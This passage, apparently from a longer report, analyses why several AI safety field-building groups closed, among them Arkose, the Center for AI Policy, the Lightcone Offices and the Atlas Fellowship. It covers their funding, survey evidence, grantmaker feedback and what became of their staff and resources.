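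What happened to the free services is less clear. Hepburn saw no need to close the AI Alignment Slack because it took little work to moderate, though he hoped someone else would take ownership of it. Linsefors kept the resource page going on her own. *Lots of Links* gives the page's last update as December 13, 2024, and the page still directed readers to the Slack for job openings, but this does not show how active the Slack is in 2026. Hepburn did not say what would happen to the newsletter or the health coaching, and it is unclear whether either continued.

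A commenter on the announcement said that AI Safety Quest, a volunteer-based group, was taking up several of AI Safety Support's main duties. Linsefors also recommends it to newcomers who feel overwhelmed, which suggests that it took on some of the guidance work. However, there was no announced handover, and Hepburn named no successor. *New homepage for AI safety resources* describes similar offerings on AISafety.com, a directory for the field, which lists events and training programs, a weekly newsletter, and advisors who hold guidance calls. Newcomers can therefore still find most of the kinds of help that AI Safety Support gave, but from several groups instead of one.

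Little is known about the other staff. The charity reported the equivalent of 2.3 full-time employees and ten volunteers in 2023, but those figures may include people working on the projects it hosted. Hepburn thanked everyone he had worked with but did not say where they were going. The charity still appeared in the register data that CivicGraph published in June 2026, almost three years after the pause, although the latest accounts there were for 2023.

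## Arkose: closed for lack of funding despite favourable feedback (2025)

Like AI Safety Support, Arkose offered free one-on-one calls about working in AI safety, but it aimed its calls at more senior people. These were mid-career machine learning professionals, such as professors and research engineers, who were fairly new to the subject. Between December 2023 and June 2025, Arkose held calls with 311 of them. Of those who gave feedback, 78 percent said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. The organization closed in 2025 after a year of unsuccessful applications to funders.

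### Finding and advising experienced researchers

Each week the team emailed 200 to 500 people from its database and invited them to book a call. The overall response rate was 2.3 percent. The largest source of calls was researchers with papers at three leading machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR). The team narrowed this list to the people it thought would benefit most, and emails to them led to 179 calls. People could also apply through the website, or a colleague could refer them.

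At its launch, Arkose advertised calls of 30 to 45 minutes. Actual calls averaged 37 minutes and ranged from 10 to 79. The adviser introduced the catastrophic risks that AI might pose, connected current safety research to the person's expertise, and went through jobs, grants and training that might suit them. If the person already had a plan, the adviser commented on it.

Only 4 percent of participants had a second or third call, so most support after the first call took other forms. The team kept a list of 41 AI safety experts and introduced participants to those with matching research interests. It also offered to check on participants' progress, and 114 of them set goals for this.

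At their average length, the 311 calls took about 190 hours in total, or less than five full working weeks over a year and a half. The cost of a call therefore depended much more on finding people and following up with them than on the conversation itself.

### What the feedback can show

Only 52 percent of participants gave feedback after their first call, and the 78 percent is a share of that group. To find the lowest possible share of all participants, suppose that nobody who skipped the survey felt any acceleration:

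0.52 × 0.78 = 0.41, or about 41 percent.

For the highest possible share, suppose that everyone who skipped it did:

0.41 + 0.48 = 0.89, or about 89 percent.

The true share is probably between these two figures. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to feel that the call had helped, it would be about 59 percent. That would still be a good result for one short conversation with a stranger.

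A bigger problem is that most respondents reported a small effect. In a 2024 update, Arkose had held 161 calls and received 86 responses. Of those who responded, 61.6 percent expected to be accelerated by up to three months, 13.9 percent by three to twelve months, and 3.5 percent (three people) reported a significant change of trajectory. On its later fundraising page, with 223 calls and 115 responses, Arkose again counted three people in its top category, and the most common answer was an acceleration of one to three months. Most of the 78 percent therefore expected to do something a little sooner, which is a much smaller effect than a change of career.

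Respondents were also predicting how much the call would change their involvement, since they answered immediately afterward, before they had time to apply for anything. Someone who has just received free advice from a friendly person may be optimistic, or may want to be polite. As with AI Safety Support's career calls, some participants might have made the same move anyway, so the survey provides little evidence of counterfactual value, meaning what the program achieved beyond what would have happened without it.

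A reader of the closing post asked whether Arkose had tracked career changes or published research. The team replied that its caution about privacy made it hard to share individual successes, and posted a graph of participants' answers from six months after their calls. These answers are better evidence than the first survey because participants had had time to act, but they are still self-reports with no comparison group.

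Arkose could have invited a random half of the authors on its list and later compared how many in each half had moved into AI safety. But with a response rate of 2.3 percent, 10,000 invitations would produce only about 230 responses. Even if one in ten of those people changed careers because of the call, the difference would be 23 people, which could easily be chance if about 100 in each half were going to move anyway. It would have worked better to delay the call by six months for some of the people who asked for one, although a busy professor may lose interest in that time.

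### A year of applications

Arkose changed leaders during 2024. Its founder, Vael Gates, became head of community at FAR AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, and stayed on as Arkose's president in an advisory role. Victoria Brook took over as executive director. While she was recruiting an operations lead, the job advertisement, *Operations Lead (Applications Closed)*, stated that Arkose was still securing funding for 2025 and beyond.

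By its own account, Arkose applied over the following year to all the major funders interested in AI safety field-building and to several minor ones. On May 8, 2025, it asked the public for help in a post titled *Arkose may be closing, but you can help* (Arkose, 2025). This did not raise enough money either. The team then decided to close rather than massively change its work to appeal to funders, citing its short runway and the lack of feedback.

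Arkose had little choice about whether to continue as it was, but it chose not to attempt a redesign. That seems sensible given what it knew. RAISE tried to redesign itself in 2019 after talking with a grantmaker, but it had misunderstood the advice. Arkose had even less information, and a new program would have needed months of work before anyone could judge it.

When a reader asked why funders had turned Arkose down despite the good survey results, the team said funders had given it very little feedback, and often none. It suggested that funders might worry that poor outreach to senior researchers could make them less interested in AI safety. The team said this was just a guess and that several factors were probably involved.

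The guess is plausible. There are a limited number of experienced researchers, and an organization that sends hundreds of emails a week could annoy many of them before it noticed. Arkose's surveys would have missed this because they went only to people who had taken a call. But there is no evidence that it happened, and an equally simple explanation is that funders were skeptical of the survey results or preferred other projects.

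One commenter on the closing post did not think any other organization was filling Arkose's niche, and said the data they had seen suggested Arkose was doing a good job. They accepted that funders have good reasons not to explain every rejection, but regretted that more wasn't known about this one. If the commenter was right about the niche, Arkose's closure was not due to another group making it redundant. But even a unique service may not be worth its cost, and the available figures are not enough to tell whether Arkose was.

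### The Center for AI Policy's public appeal

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied the US Congress for binding AI safety laws, also ran out of money in the spring of 2025. It was an advocacy group, not a support organization, but it approached many of the same funders and said far more publicly about being turned down.

In May, CAIP's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote that it would have to shut down unless it received more funding within 30 days. It had about $150,000 in cash, enough to last until the end of May, and spent about $133,000 a month, mostly on salaries and health insurance for a team of ten. He planned to use whatever remained to pay for unused leave and unforeseen expenses, and to keep the operations manager on for an orderly closure.

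The shortage surprised him because in 2024 several donors had written six-figure checks after half-hour video calls. He had needed about 80 hours to find each new employee but only about one hour to raise that person's salary for a year, so he hired as fast as he could find good candidates. In 2025 CAIP's funding fell by more than half. Eight funders turned it down, including Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and the LTFF. He wrote that CAIP's reputation among funders "seems to have quietly plummeted".

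He still had five possible sources of money, but the timing was bad. One grant decision was due in June, the SFF would probably not pay until September or October, and a third funder had not yet agreed to accept an application. He also saw no good way to shrink CAIP. It had two lobbyists for all 535 members of Congress, and he argued that they could not do their jobs without the policy, communications and organizing staff behind them. Arkose had refused to change its work to suit funders, while CAIP was already committed to a size that depended on their continued goodwill.

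Readers disagreed about whether to help. One donated $10,000 after sleeping on it, though they had wondered why CAIP had waited until it had 30 days left. Another warned of adverse selection, arguing that an organization that appeals to the public after specialist funders have refused it is likely to be weaker than average, because the specialists often know something they are reluctant to say openly. Before giving, this reader would want to know why the funders had declined, and to disagree with their reasons.

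That warning is fair, but the eight refusals may not have been independent. Green-Lowe reported that some funders had heard from third parties that CAIP was not a valuable opportunity. If several funders had relied on the same few people, a donor who counted the refusals would overestimate the evidence against CAIP. AI Safety Support's donor had made a related mistake by treating a fund's silence as a judgment of its merit.

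Jakub Kraus wrote in CAIP's newsletter, *AI Policy Weekly #77*, that CAIP was closing for lack of funding, though new donations might still revive it. In June, Green-Lowe said that CAIP had ceased operations "for now". He kept the corporation and website in existence and said he would return full time if money became available.

### Mistakes at CAIP and the standard for advocacy

A former CAIP employee later gave a more mixed explanation, saying that CAIP had hired too quickly, which left some people in unsuitable roles and the team short of technical expertise. A restructuring solved only part of this. The staff also disagreed about direction, and two members of the founding team left early. While preparing this account, the former employee heard from several people familiar with the funders that CAIP's own shortcomings were the main reason it had struggled to raise money, and came to give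 them more weight.

The same person still thought funders held advocacy to too high a standard. They estimated that advocacy received less than 3 percent of AI safety funding, though this is a rough figure because many grants are never made public. Funders worry that a clumsy advocate could make AI safety a partisan issue or help pass a bad law that is hard to repeal. The former employee accepted that these risks justify a higher standard than for research, but not one as high as funders were applying. They argued that AI was becoming a political issue anyway and that careful advocates might reduce the harm. They also admitted that nobody really knew how much CAIP had achieved. It had held 406 meetings with congressional offices, and three offices had accepted its edits to draft bills, but those bills did not pass.

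Green-Lowe emphasized the departure of his co-founder, Thomas Larsen, in the spring of 2024. Larsen had concluded that political change was harder than he had expected and that the work did not suit the skills he wanted to use. Green-Lowe believed funders had given his departure far too much weight. It may have influenced them, but Green-Lowe was inferring their reasons, much as Arkose's team was.

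### Should funders explain a rejection?

Green-Lowe also criticized how AI safety funders make decisions in general. He had spent five years helping to run grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 US counties, where applicants knew the scoring rules in advance. For example, a housing program could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised. He wanted AI safety funders to publish similar criteria, score each application against them, and explain in writing any decision to overrule the score. He said CAIP had never known how many meetings or changes to legislation a funder expected for $2 million, and that if it had known, it might have declined the money or changed its plans.

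In his May appeal, Green-Lowe had written that none of the funders had any specific critiques they were able to share. But Open Philanthropy's final email to CAIP, which he published in June, contained criticism. Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's policy thinking but doubted its political skills. It also found the lobbying record better than it had first thought, but still not strong enough given how little money was available for advocacy groups. Green-Lowe considered this too vague because the email included no scores, benchmarks or explanation of how Open Philanthropy had judged political skill. The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as a reason, since CAIP received one that it could not easily act on. Arkose often received no reason at all.

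Other funders told him less. Longview wrote that it had more promising opportunities in AI policy than its donors could fund. The LTFF sent a standard rejection in March 2024, saying it had too many applications to give individual feedback. The SFF passed on anonymous comments from its recommenders and allowed one round of follow-up questions, but one recommender admitted to mainly deferring to people in Washington.

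Grantmakers defended their methods in conversations with Green-Lowe. One feared that groups would chase any published target, for instance by arranging hundreds of pointless meetings with junior congressional staff. An LTFF manager said that the fund deliberately employed people with different principles and so had no single set of criteria. Internally, though, managers scored applications from -5 to +5, and the fund approved those whose average passed a threshold, which was 2.9 at one point.

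Another LTFF manager had suggested comparing projects in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. A project that lowered the risk by 0.01 percentage points would count for 100. The manager later concluded that such estimates were very hard to get right and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on judgment. Green-Lowe thought a rough estimate would still be better than none. He is right that writing criteria down makes hidden preferences easier to notice, but a rubric doesn't give grantmakers information they lack. Grantmakers scoring housing programs could count apartments, whereas nobody could observe how much a meeting in Congress, or a 37-minute call, had reduced the risk from AI.

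A funder could have helped Arkose with a much smaller change, by telling it in one sentence whether the problem was the evidence or the whole idea of emailing senior researchers. Arkose could have collected better evidence, but it could not have changed its audience without becoming a different organization. Giving the reason privately would also have avoided the harm that public criticism can do to a group still looking for money elsewhere.

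The drawback for funders is that applicants argue back. Green-Lowe said he would probably have accepted a rejection that identified people CAIP had offended or showed that its proposals were unrealistic, but he did not accept Open Philanthropy's doubts about CAIP's political skills. A grantmaker with hundreds of applications might reasonably expect many such disputes, and the SFF's limit of one round of questions seems a workable compromise.

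### Staff and resources after the closures

CAIP's staff had some warning. Green-Lowe had encouraged them to look for other jobs, and several were doing so by the May appeal. The communications director had already left to write a book. In the last normal week, others finished an estimate of what CAIP's proposed law would cost and an article on how companies test their models. Kraus hoped to keep writing for the newsletter's readers in a personal capacity. Green-Lowe later said he would consider a full-time job in recruiting. The former employee who described CAIP's mistakes also compiled its internal documents for anyone who wanted to start a similar group.

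Less is known about what Arkose's staff did next. The closing post mentions only that they would "pursue other options", and Brook's personal page still describes her as running the organization. The team named no successor but remained enthusiastic about this kind of outreach, despite the risks, and Brook offered to talk with anyone who wanted to try it.

Arkose expected its online resources to stay available but be updated less often. Brook's site hosts a copy of Arkose's pages, with its reading list, its database of AI safety researchers and its list of jobs and grants. The jobs and grants list, *Learn more context on large-scale risks from advanced AI*, still includes career development and transition funding, which is apparently the program that Coefficient Giving passed to BlueDot in September 2026.

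## The Lightcone Offices: closed because the organizers doubted the work was good (2023)

Arkose and the Center for AI Policy closed because they could not find funders. Lightcone Infrastructure closed its free workspace in Berkeley, California, on March 24, 2023, although one of its organizers expected Open Philanthropy to keep paying for it. Oliver Habryka, who led Lightcone, had come to suspect that the field the office supported might be doing more harm than good. Lightcone itself stayed in operation and still runs LessWrong, an online forum for the rationalist community and for much of the discussion of AI safety.

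### A free office in Berkeley

Lightcone grew out of the team behind that forum. In *The LessWrong Team is now Lightcone Infrastructure, come work with us!*, Habryka (2021) explained that the old name no longer fitted because the team now also made grants, ran events and offered office space to organizations concerned with humanity's long-term future. Habryka was also the LTFF manager who had doubted RAISE's course.

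The offices opened in August 2021 in rooms rented from WeWork, a shared-workspace company. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Habryka and Pace (2023) estimated that 500 to 600 people used them over a year and a half, including guests and people who came only for parties. A core group of at least 100 people had nearly permanent access.

The offices cost about $110,000 a month, of which $70,000 was rent, $35,000 food and drink, and $5,000 contractors. Staff time added roughly $75,000 a year. The organizers thought they had paid about one and a half times the rent they needed to, in exchange for speed and flexibility. WeWork could have the office running in three weeks, whereas an ordinary lease would have taken longer to arrange and lasted one to two years. They also had a second floor for five or six months, and one organizer later put the total cost closer to $3 million.

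### Habryka's argument

Habryka explained his reasons to members on the office's Slack, and the public post, *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, consists mostly of copies of those messages. A colleague wrote in the comments that the team was still working through its thoughts and had wanted to publish its reasoning quickly, without presenting a settled position.

The argument starts from the premise that infrastructure such as an office helps whoever uses it, so its value depends on what those people do. Habryka had assumed that effective altruism, AI alignment research and the rationalist community were together roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems. If so, almost anything that helped them grow was worth doing.

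By January 2023 he no longer trusted this assumption, most obviously because of FTX. He thought its fraud was unusual in scale but not in its causes, because he saw similar carelessness about honesty, and readiness to justify aggressive plans by their expected results, in much of the community around him.

His other main reason was the field's role in the AI industry. He believed that its people and ideas had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and had probably brought powerful AI closer. He would have felt better about a world without any of the three, though he was quite uncertain. He also guessed that safety researchers had helped make AI profitable through their work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. As he understood Anthropic's plan, the company would develop powerful systems itself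 to have influence when they became dangerous. He worried that this depended heavily on trusting its leaders.

Habryka then argued that Lightcone's projects "pretty indiscriminately grow and accelerate the things around us", so if the field was harmful overall, growing it would do more harm. He wasn't sure the field was harmful, but he thought the chance was high enough that he couldn't justify the effort and money. He expected that in many possible futures, perhaps most, he would regain his conviction and go back to building up the community.

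He also wrote that he respected many of the people in the office. This is consistent with the rest of his argument, because an office can do harm overall even if most of its members do good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an office helps ten people, eight of whom each do 1 unit of good and two of whom each do 5 units of harm. The total is 8 − 10 = −2. If the organizers could identify one of the two harmful members and turn that person away, the total would be 8 − 5 = +3, so whether this office does good depends on how well the organizers can choose its members.

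One reader, who had assumed that Lightcone could admit whomever it liked, asked about this. Ben Pace, Habryka's colleague, replied that he had tried to be a good custodian of the effective altruism community, so he had admitted members in good standing even when he had little respect for their work. In the last year, he had relied mainly on signs such as widely read research or funding from Open Philanthropy or FTX. He had come to think that these were weak evidence of a person's ethics or the quality of their thinking.

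A stricter policy would have needed some agreement about which work was good. Someone who had worked at the offices almost from the beginning advised the founders of a similar space to choose people who wanted to understand agents (systems that pursue goals) over people who wanted to reduce risk from AI. Another reader strongly disagreed, because this would tie the space to one approach to safety research.

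Some of Habryka's worries were about the offices themselves. He feared that by founding them he had entrenched a social hierarchy based on things he didn't care about. He had given in to strong pressure to exclude people who were interesting but slightly awkward, and thought this was probably a terrible mistake. Several researchers had told him they thought more clearly away from Berkeley, though he didn't know whether their work had improved.

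He had written much of this in October 2022, before FTX failed, so the collapse strengthened doubts he already had. In the same message, he suspected that a good part of his criticism came from feeling alienated as his surroundings became more professional and lost things he had liked. He wrote that people in that position often invent fancy rationalizations for preferring the way things used to be. He also felt somewhat threatened by the growing expectation that anyone contributing to AI safety should have advanced machine learning skills. These admissions do not refute his argument, but they are a reason to give more weight to the parts that other people could check, such as who the offices admitted and where those people went to work.

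### Pace's reasons

Pace agreed with the decision, but many of his reasons were practical. Lightcone was renovating the Rose Garden Inn, a run-down Berkeley hotel it had bought with a loan from Jaan Tallinn, the SFF's main donor. Pace thought he had to spend at least 20 percent of his week in a space, and ideally about half, to notice problems and see how its culture was changing. Moving between two sites would have taken much of his time and attention.

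Pace also found it hard to experiment with an office. Once an organization has promised people desks and lunch, it mostly has to provide them and keep out of the way. Participants in the MATS training program had come for two and a half months at a time. He would have preferred to meet such people at a four-day workshop and then invest more in a few of them. He was disappointed that members had done little for one another. A few had run talks and exercises for everyone, but he saw little new collaboration except between people who had long known each other.

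Lightcone had originally planned to move the offices into the Inn, which would have left it with one site, so the cost of running two does not fully explain the closure. Pace's dissatisfaction with offices as a format and Habryka's doubts about the field better explain why the team dropped that plan.

Pace also had doubts about the field. He thought it had attracted more careerists and that many of its resources were going to projects he considered lacking in integrity. But in the comments he distinguished his position from Habryka's. He had wanted to move on mainly because he thought the team could do something greater, and he had considered the offices worth running even in their last six months, when he already expected to leave. Habryka wanted to find out whether the offices were improving the world at all. On Pace's view, it would have been good for another group to take over the offices,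 but on Habryka's, a successor might have continued the harm.

Several readers wondered whether the offices had really closed because of money. Pace didn't think cost had much to do with it, and expected that Open Philanthropy would have kept funding the offices at the same price. One reader argued that it should not have, claiming that the same money could support 50 new people in Europe. This reader estimated that the offices added the equivalent of ten full-time people's work, assuming that 30 people worked there full time and would each have been a third less productive elsewhere.

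The reader had overestimated spending at $185,000 a month by counting a year of staff time as a monthly cost. With the correct figure of about $116,000, the money would support 31 people at the same rate, which is still three times the assumed benefit of the offices. But the result depends heavily on the number of users. If 100 people had worked there full time, the offices would have added about 33 months of work every month, slightly more than those 31 people would have done. The assumed gain of a third is also a guess. One MATS participant estimated that they had learned more than three times as fast at the offices as they had with no other alignment researchers around, but a newcomer probably gains more from good company than an established researcher.

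Pace doubted that paying 50 people would produce much useful research, because in his experience people given free money with no strong team around them rarely do hard and specific things with it. He also argued that Lightcone's spending had not taken money from other projects, since the large funders had more than they could find uses for. That view was common before FTX collapsed, but by January 2023 it was much less convincing because Open Philanthropy expected to be more selective.

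### Readers' objections

One reader did not see how events from more than seven years earlier, such as the founding of OpenAI, justified closing an office in 2023. They asked for examples of harm from the previous six months, or from the offices themselves. An organizer replied that FTX had failed within those six months, and that leading people to work at OpenAI and Anthropic had been "a huge component" of the offices.

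The second part of the reply matters more, because it describes how the offices could have contributed to the harm Habryka feared. The organizer did not say how many people had taken such jobs after working there, or how many would have taken them anyway. The reader, who did similar field-building in France, was surprised and thought the obvious response was to stop doing that particular thing. Lightcone could perhaps have tried this by no longer hosting recruiters or people who planned to join the companies, although members' career plans are hard to police.

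Pace gave a different example of how an office might do harm. A charismatic person with terrible ethics could gain standing in the community, get a desk, recruit talented colleagues who wanted to do good, and lead them into something corrupt. He thought that if the offices had existed when Sam Bankman-Fried was starting his first company, Lightcone would have invited him. Another reader doubted that such a person could gain standing without already having money or power. Pace disagreed, saying that Bankman-Fried had been part of the community for years and had persuaded respected members to work with him and fund him.

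Another objection was that the argument depends on pessimism about alignment research. One reader had lowered their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 80 percent to between 1 and 10 percent, mainly because they now expected researchers to be able to solve alignment by ordinary trial and error. They concluded that Lightcone's effect had been massively positive, though they still supported closing the offices. Someone replied that easy alignment would not by itself show that Lightcone had helped. A third person suggested why it might, arguing that safety researchers sometimes make AI more capable as a side effect, but that their contribution to safety probably outweighs this harm if alignment is fairly easy. If alignment is very hard, they achieve little for safety while still speeding up AI.

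Habryka was pessimistic about the researchers as well as the problem. He thought a really substantial fraction of them were mainly trying to make alignment look like a legitimate field instead of trying to solve it. One commenter put that share at only 10 to 20 percent. Rohin Shah, who worked on safety at DeepMind, agreed that the description fit a fair amount of his team's work, especially his own, and defended that work as useful. But he called it "pretty wild" to describe all of DeepMind's safety work that way, and listed several of its research projects. Another commenter suspected that the estimates differed partly because some people were counting researchers who build more capable models at AI companies and others were not.

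The objection seems partly right. Much of the harm Habryka described comes from speeding up AI, and how bad that is depends heavily on how hard alignment turns out to be. But an optimist about alignment could still worry about FTX, dishonesty and social pressure at the offices.

Another reader pointed out that even a harmful field contains useful projects, and that an analysis that lists only harms tends to reach a negative conclusion. Pace had looked for benefits before the closure and found some he hadn't known about, but the post doesn't include them.

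### Eight weeks' notice

Pace announced the closure to members on January 26, 2023, and the offices stayed open until March 24. In the weeks before the announcement, he interviewed the leaders of FAR AI, AI Impacts and Encultured AI, the three organizations that used the offices as their main workplace. He also interviewed 13 individuals. The conversations lasted 45 minutes on average. He asked how a closure would affect people, what would make it easier, and what they thought of the wider field.

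He judged from these conversations that the notice period was long enough to avoid disrupting MATS mentorships and to let the organizations make new plans. He invited anyone who would still be left in difficulty to contact the team. He also offered to introduce members to WeWork so they could rent their rooms directly, at $1,000 to $6,000 a month depending on the number of desks. Members could send anonymous feedback, discuss the reasons and their own plans on Slack, or question the team over lunch the next day. Lightcone was also closing the Lighthouses, where visitors could stay for up to three weeks. One had already shut, and the other would stay open for a few more months.

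The interviews seem to have influenced how Lightcone closed the offices more than whether it did. Pace was more hopeful afterwards about building something similar in future, but he and Habryka kept to their decision to close. That is defensible, since the tenants had an interest in keeping a free office and were poorly placed to judge whether the whole field was harmful. The tenants did know about their own leases, staff and visitors, and Pace asked them about these before setting the date.

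Lightcone could close the offices in this orderly way partly because it was not about to run out of money, unlike the Center for AI Policy in 2025. Eight weeks was still a short time to find, furnish and fund a new office, and FAR AI managed it only with outside help.

### Where the resident organizations went

FAR AI opened FAR Labs, a coworking space in downtown Berkeley, that same March. Open Philanthropy recommended a $280,000 grant for it. AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, moved in. In the group's April 17 newsletter, Stewart (2023) thanked FAR for organizing the new office and Lightcone for hosting the group over the previous year and a half.

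*Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space* reported that FAR Labs had around 30 members about six months after opening and was looking for more. By December it had about 40, including MATS and several independent researchers, according to *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023). Members' dues covered all or nearly all of its daily costs, and grants were to pay for programs, workshops and outside visitors. Open Philanthropy later recommended another $1.7 million over three years, according to Good Ventures.

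It is less clear where Encultured AI moved its office. The company now operates as HealthcareAgents, according to the Foresight Institute's profile of its chief executive, *Andrew Critch*.

Lightcone did not transfer the program or name a successor, so FAR Labs was not a formal handover. But two of the three resident organizations ended up sharing an office again, with support from Open Philanthropy, which had also been one of Lightcone's main funders. A reader of the closing post noticed this and asked what difference the closure would make if the same work continued nearby.

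The closure probably changed little for the organizations that moved to new offices. They lost some time to the move, but their work continued, whether it was useful or harmful. The closure may have had a larger effect on people outside those organizations. FAR Labs had room for fewer than half as many people as had regular access to the Lightcone Offices, gave priority to organizations over individuals, and charged for membership. Some independent researchers and occasional visitors must have gone elsewhere or worked from home, but nobody seems to have counted them. Lightcone also stopped lending its time and reputation to the field, which was the part of the outcome that Habryka could control.

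### Lighthaven

Lightcone finished renovating the Rose Garden Inn and turned it into Lighthaven, a venue for conferences, retreats and training programs. This made some readers doubt how much the team had changed its mind. In early 2025, one asked whether Lighthaven was basically a more expensive version of the offices Lightcone had closed as possibly harmful, and whether the team had decided that the field was fine after all.

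One of the organizers replied that Lighthaven was quite different from the offices. Lighthaven charges for most things, which in the team's experience makes relationships less strange and less sycophantic than when everyone depends on a free gift. It mostly hosts programs and has only 10 to 20 permanent residents, including Lightcone's own staff, whereas 100 or more people had regular access to the offices. The organizer felt good about supporting everyone in the smaller group, but would have been at least very conflicted about giving the same support to everyone who used the offices. Lighthaven also holds large events for people from neighboring communities, which the organizer thought made it less insular.

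Pace added that the team regretted investing in that particular field but had never concluded that physical spaces were unimportant. In his original message, he had said he would prefer something like an ongoing festival of workshops and retreats, perhaps with a small office for independent researchers. Lighthaven fits that description fairly closely. An outside organizer made a similar distinction in *Thoughts on running an office & community space in San Francisco*, listing FAR Labs as an example of a coworking space and Lighthaven as a place for events.

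Having fewer residents addresses Habryka's original concern most directly, because Lightcone can know 20 people well and choose them for reasons other than their standing in the community. Charging discourages people who come only because something is free, and it shows that customers value the space, but a harmful organization with plenty of money can pay as easily as a good one. Lighthaven also hosts MATS, which had used the old offices, so Lightcone still helps to train new safety researchers. Lightcone can turn down a program without closing the venue, whereas it had found it much harder to exclude individual members from the offices.

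## Atlas Fellowship and Training for Good: programs their organizers judged less promising than the alternatives (2022–2023)

The Atlas Fellowship offered scholarships and summer programs to high school students. It closed in November 2023 because, in a co-founder's view, it had done some good but less than he had hoped, and its staff could now do more elsewhere. Habryka, by contrast, closed the Lightcone Offices because he feared they might be doing harm. About a year before Atlas closed, Training for Good, a charity that prepared people for careers with a large social impact, ended six of its roughly seven programs to concentrate on the one that seemed to work best.

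### Scholarships for high school students

Jonas Vollmer, Ashley Lin and a third co-founder started Atlas in 2022. Their launch announcement, *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*, offered about 100 students from around the world a $50,000 scholarship and an all-expenses-paid summer program. Atlas ran five 11-day programs that year, four in Berkeley and one in the UK.

The Atlas Fellowship aimed to find exceptional teenagers early and interest them in large problems. Students discussed probability, Chinese history, global poverty, how to make the most of college, and artificial intelligence. AI became a special focus in 2023, but the program was not an AI safety course. Open Philanthropy classed its support for the fellowship as part of its work on growing the community of people who try to reduce global catastrophic risks.

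Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund had each given $5 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum wiki entry *Atlas Fellowship*. Open Philanthropy added $1.8 million in December 2022, after the Future Fund had collapsed, and later recommended another $2 million. These four grants total $13.8 million, and Atlas reported about $14 million in total revenue for 2022 to 2024 in its tax filings, summarized in Lucido Data's *Atlas Fellowship Inc*. The closeness of the two totals suggests that most of the Future Fund's money arrived before FTX failed, although some of the revenue was rent and Atlas may have had other donors.

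### The dispute over the cost

In February 2023, a critic asked on the EA Forum why 100 high school students needed $50,000 each. The critic had attended SPARC, a free program that teaches reasoning skills to teenagers, and disclosed that Atlas had rejected their application. They calculated that the advertised prizes, including smaller awards and a $1 million fund for student projects, totaled $6.74 million. Including venues and instructors, they estimated the cost at $80,000 to $90,000 per fellow.

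They mainly argued that SPARC and a similar program already attracted talented students without large scholarships. They guessed that half the money would have drawn 80 to 90 percent of the same applicants. They had also heard from friends in the program that many fellows had parents who could easily pay for college.

Several fellows replied that the money was useful because they did not have to spend it on tuition. One said it made possible a gap year of unpaid work abroad that their parents would probably not have funded. Another cited a poll in which 36 of 50 to 60 fellows said a full scholarship would help their careers or reduce their loans. The critic's side pointed out that students had a reason to say yes if it might get them more money. A different defender answered the point about rich families by arguing that a program has to offer more to attract students who don't need the money.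 Attracting them helps only if they go on to do something they would not have done anyway, and Atlas was too new for anyone to know whether they would.

The discussion also covered rumors of wasteful spending. One commenter said a coffee table rumored to have cost $10,000 had actually cost a little over $2,000. Lightcone had since bought it from Atlas for the hotel it was renovating. An organizer declined to answer the post, saying that it had leaked documents and made accusations against a student. Some readers who shared the critic's doubts about the scholarships also objected to the post's methods.

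The tax filings support the critic's estimate fairly well. Atlas spent $8.1 million in 2022, or about $73,000 for each of the 111 fellows it reported on its website. By April 2023 it had cut the scholarship to $10,000. The cut came after both the dispute and the loss of the Future Fund, so either could have caused it.

Atlas remained expensive to run after it cut its scholarship by 80 percent. In 2023 it spent $4.5 million and gave awards to 99 fellows and 134 finalists, according to Intellispect, a site that republishes charities' tax filings. Spending per fellow was $45,000, only about 40 percent less than before. Most of the money went to things other than scholarships, although much of the argument had been about the scholarship's size. Premises alone cost $1.1 million, of which Atlas earned back $364,000 in rent.

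### The decision to close

Vollmer announced the closure in an open letter, Atlas Fellowship's *November 2023 Update* (2023), and gave three reasons. He had hoped to expand to hundreds of students a year, but funders were now unlikely to support that. The program had helped talented young people take on ambitious projects, but "to a lesser degree than I initially hoped". He and other staff also expected to have more impact by working on AI safety themselves, because AI was advancing so fast.

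The first of these was Vollmer's complaint about funding for growth. At the 2023 cost, a program for 300 students would have needed about $13.5 million a year, whereas Open Philanthropy's two later grants totaled $3.8 million. A short summary on the EA Forum mentioned only a changed funding landscape, which makes it sound as though Atlas could not pay its bills.

Staying at the same size would also have required new money. Atlas ended 2023 with $2.9 million in cash but owed $3.2 million, nearly all in scholarships and other grants. Counting its other assets, it had about $800,000 left after these debts, or two months of spending at that year's rate. The letter does not mention whether Open Philanthropy would have paid for another summer with 100 students. Atlas therefore had more choice than Arkose, which had been turned down by every major funder it approached, but less than its bank balance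 suggests.

Vollmer's judgment about impact is hard to check. He wrote that it followed a thorough evaluation and long conversations with fellows and advisers, but he gave no figures and did not say what he had hoped for. Founders usually have an interest in describing their work as a success, so his admission that it fell short deserves some weight. But a student who attends at 16 may not start a career for six years or more. During the February dispute, a fellow who had also worked for Atlas thought it would take five to ten years to see whether the program had been worthwhile. Vollmer closed it less than two years after launching it, so he must have relied on early signs, such as the projects that fellows had started.

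The slow payoff may also explain why rapid progress in AI made a program for high school students less attractive to people who still cared about the same risks. If powerful AI might arrive within a decade, a teenager who needs several years of education has less time to contribute than an adult who can start work immediately. Vollmer did not make this argument in the letter.

### Paying the scholarships

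Atlas still had obligations to its students after closing the program. Fellows could leave their scholarships unused for years, and one fellow wrote in February 2023 that most had barely used theirs. In the November letter, Atlas did not mention this money, but it referred current high school students to a list of books, resources and other programs.

Atlas kept its legal entity, and in 2024 it was still paying earlier award winners who requested money for approved academic or professional expenses, according to the tax filing quoted in Impala's *Atlas Fellowship Inc*. By then it had no paid officers. Its total assets fell from $4 million to $2.2 million over the year, but its spending exceeded its revenue by only about $190,000, so most of the fall must have come from paying scholarships it had counted as expenses in earlier years. On these figures, it paid out roughly $1.6 million and still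 owed about the same amount at the end of 2024.

Atlas had recorded the scholarships as debts when it awarded them and had kept cash to cover most of them, so it could dismiss its staff and stop its programs without breaking its promises. Future Fund grantees had no such protection. Other organizations that promise money over several years could copy Atlas's arrangement.

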